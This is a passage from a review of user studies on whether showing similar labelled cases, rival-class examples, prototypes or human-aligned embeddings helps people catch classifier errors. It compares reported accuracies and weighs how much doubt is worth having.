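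Every group saw examples, so the result could mean that pictures of rival species helped people, that five pictures of one species misled them, or both. The earlier bird studies make the second explanation at least partly believable.

Rival cases don't always make users question the AI, as the skin-lesion display with images for all seven diagnoses showed. PCNN limits the choice to answers the classifier gives a high probability and shows one picture of each, so users have much less to look at.

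### Typical cases and lookalikes

Showing users the nearest neighbour from the predicted class may make a mistake harder to notice. If a network mistakes a badly written 4 for a 7, the nearest 7 in its archive is likely to be a badly written one that resembles the 4, so the label will look reasonable. An ordinary 7 would make the mistake easier to see.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this with the unfamiliar Kannada digits from their earlier experiment. Their method first finds the image regions that matter most for each digit, then builds a prototype by taking the median of each pixel over all training images of that digit. It selects the three training images of the predicted digit that differ least from the prototype in the important regions. This ranking doesn't use the image being classified, so the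 selected cases are closer to prototypes than to neighbours in the usual sense.

Some of the 98 people recruited online saw these typical cases, and the rest saw ordinary nearest neighbours. The network was wrong on half of the 36 images.

| | Nearest neighbours | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong labels (5 = correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of right labels (5 = correct) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
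| Correct judgments | 65% | 70% |
| Time per image | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

Typical cases made people more critical of wrong labels without making them more critical of right ones, and people decided faster. No other design in this section did all three. The effect is modest, though, and was found with clean, centred images of digits, for which a median image makes sense. The median of a thousand photographs of birds in different poses would be a blur. People did not find typical cases more helpful or trust the system more, so a developer who relied on a satisfaction survey would have missed the improvement.

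Showing an ordinary 7 helps a user see that the network is wrong, but it is a less faithful explanation of the network's decision. The odd 7 better explains why the network went wrong, so a developer debugging the network may want to see that one.

A different remedy is to change what the network treats as similar. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, asked crowdworkers to look at a reference image and two others and choose the one more like the reference. They collected 4,000 such choices for butterflies and moths and 2,000 for chest X-rays, then trained a network to classify the images and agree with the choices at once. For each choice, the training penalty was:

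max(d(r, a) − d(r, b) + 1, 0)

Here r is the reference, a is the image people chose, b is the one they rejected, and d is the distance between embeddings. If a is 3 away from r and b is 3.4 away, the penalty is 0.6. The penalty is zero when b is at least 1 further from r than a is. The ordinary penalty for classification errors had equal weight.

Lay people then classified new images with the help of one labelled case from each class and no prediction from the AI.

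| Cases shown, one from each class | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or normal |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest, ordinary embedding | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest, embedding trained on people's choices | 95.3% | 79.1% |

With the ordinary embedding, nearest neighbours were worse than random cases for butterflies and no better for X-rays, although the classifier was about 97% accurate on both tasks. A network can evidently classify accurately and still choose examples that don't help people. Liu and colleagues also asked people which embedding's neighbour from the same class looked more like the image. For butterflies, people chose the new embedding's neighbour only 53.2% of the time. Such a small preference can hardly explain a 35-point gain in accuracy, so much of the benefit probably came from better examples of the other class, which fits the results with rival birds.

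The same technique can be used to persuade. In another condition, people saw the nearest case from the class the AI predicted and the furthest case from the other class. Their accuracy with the new embedding rose to 97.8% for butterflies and 90.0% for X-rays, because the display steered them towards the classifier's answer, which was nearly always right. When the classifier is wrong, the display will steer people just as firmly towards the mistake. Liu and colleagues used this condition to test their embedding and do not recommend it for real decisions. They also warn against making the prediction with one network and finding the supporting cases with another trained only on what looks similar to people, because this would persuade users without justifying the prediction.

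### Letting users steer the search

The similarities a program uses to find cases are often not the ones that matter to an expert. A pathologist comparing tissue samples may care about the shape of the glands in one case and a small group of cells in the next. In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) built tools that let pathologists correct the search for similar images by marking a region of the image, picking out a good result to find more like it, or asking for more or less of a medical concept.

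The pathologists preferred these tools to an ordinary search and found the resulting images more useful for diagnosis, with no loss of accuracy. They also tested the algorithm by changing a search to see how it responded and to work out whether an odd result was its error or their own. They could not have run these tests with a fixed set of neighbours. The tools also raised their trust in the algorithm, but the study can't show whether that trust was deserved because it did not give them wrong diagnoses to reject.

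Several people in the income and biography study similarly asked to change a fact about the person and see whether the prediction changed. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh, Lewis and colleagues present a tool that allows this for electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. A doctor can edit the trace in medically meaningful ways and watch the prediction and its nearest neighbours change. The screen also summarises the neighbours' outcomes as a group. In a study with 14 physicians, the tool helped them connect the model's uncertainty to medical factors better than importance scores did. Like the pathologists' study, this one provides more evidence about understanding than about catching errors.

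### Holding back the AI's answer

Tim Miller argued in 2023 for "evaluative AI", which gives evidence for and against each answer the user is considering instead of recommending one. Users then have no recommendation to defer to. Similar cases suit this approach well because a system can show the nearest case for each possible diagnosis and let the doctor compare them. Liu and colleagues' display with one case from each class is close to this idea.

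Federico Cabitza and colleagues have proposed a similar approach called "frictional AI", meaning support that deliberately makes the user do some of the work. In a 2024 experiment, they had 16 orthopaedists look for fractures in X-rays of the spine. The doctors answered alone, then saw similar cases with and without a fracture, and answered again. They were more confident afterwards and felt that the cases had helped, especially the less experienced ones. But their accuracy did not improve notably, so the result was not clearly a success.

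Hiding the prediction does not make a display neutral, because the program still chooses the cases. If the network has assigned a patient to the wrong class, the case from that class may look like the better match.

The larger drawback of withholding the AI's answer is that users lose good advice along with the bad. Lay people using the best neutral display classified 79.1% of the chest X-rays correctly, while the classifier, whose answers they didn't see, classified 97.3% correctly. Withholding the answer makes more sense when the user knows things the AI doesn't, or when the AI isn't much better than the user.

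Asking people to answer before they see the advice is a milder measure. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other ways of slowing people down in 2021. The measures reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations alone, but people liked the systems less. None of the experiments on similar cases described so far varied whether people answered before seeing the advice, so we don't know how much answering first contributed to their results. It is clearly not enough on its own, because the people who saw unlabelled birds had all answered first.

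### Practice before and during use

Examples may also make people better at the task itself, and someone who knows the task has less need to take the AI's word. Schemmer and colleagues tested this by asking participants to name eight birds before the main task and eight after it, without advice. The group that had seen labelled examples improved by 0.63 birds on average, while the group that had seen only the AI's answers got worse by 0.19. The difference was significant (p = 0.04), even though nobody had received feedback and half of the AI's answers had been wrong, though the labels on the examples were always correct.

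It is less clear that this learning made people better at resisting wrong advice. In the study's statistical model, people who learned more also had a higher RSR, but when the researchers analysed the groups separately, that link was significant only in the group that had seen no examples. The experiment also did not assign people to learn more or less, so attentive people may have both learned more and resisted wrong advice better. A protective effect of learning would fit the medical trial in which practice protected residents from a misleading earlier case, though that benefit lasted a week and the bird test came right after the task.

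Examples can also introduce users to an AI system. *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI* (Lee, Ng and colleagues, 2024) describes such an introduction for therapists who assess how well stroke patients move. A small neural network rated videos of patients raising a cup to the mouth. Therapists could explore a map of similar past patients and see, for each one, how well the network had performed and how closely human therapists had agreed on the rating. This display gave more information about the cases than any in the experiments above.

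Sixteen therapists used the system with and without this introduction, and saw feature-based explanations both times. Half of the ratings were wrong. Therapists decided correctly 89.6% of the time with the examples and 88.9% without them, a difference of about one decision. The paper's discussion reports a gain of 2.7 points, which its table does not support.

Another result favours the examples, but the therapists' judgments with and without them were not equally accurate to begin with. On cases where the network was wrong, the therapists' F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, fell by 7 points from 86 after they saw its rating if they had used the examples, and by 11 points from 79 if they had not. Both times, the therapists did slightly worse overall with the AI than without it. Showing people the AI's record in advance is still a sensible idea, but this study gives little evidence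 that it works.

### How much doubt is worth having?

As with marked patches, showing examples from rival species looks more helpful in an experiment full of AI errors than it would be in normal use, where the PCNN system is right about 88.6% of the time. If people reacted as they did in the experiment, then in 1,000 photographs they would catch 31 more wrong labels but also reject 99 more correct ones than if all the examples came from the predicted species. The share of labels they judged correctly would fall from 83.2% to 76.3%.

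The rivals are therefore worth showing for every photograph only if accepting a wrong label is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one. People might become less suspicious once they noticed that the AI was usually right, and they would then reject fewer labels, both right and wrong.

Showing examples can also slow users down. In Schemmer and colleagues' study, paid participants who saw labelled examples took 12 minutes 36 seconds on average to finish, 40% longer than the 9 minutes taken by those who saw only the AI's answers. In Lee and colleagues' study, therapists were faster after the introduction, taking 45 seconds per assessment compared with 60 seconds without it, but these times exclude the time spent exploring the examples.

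Based on the figures from the PCNN experiment, users make more correct judgments with examples from rival species when the AI is right less than about 71% of the time, and with examples from the predicted species when it is right more often. A system with a reliable confidence score could therefore show rivals only for photographs where its confidence is low. This would save users time on easy cases and make them more doubtful where errors are most common, but it would do nothing about the errors the AI makes with high confidence.
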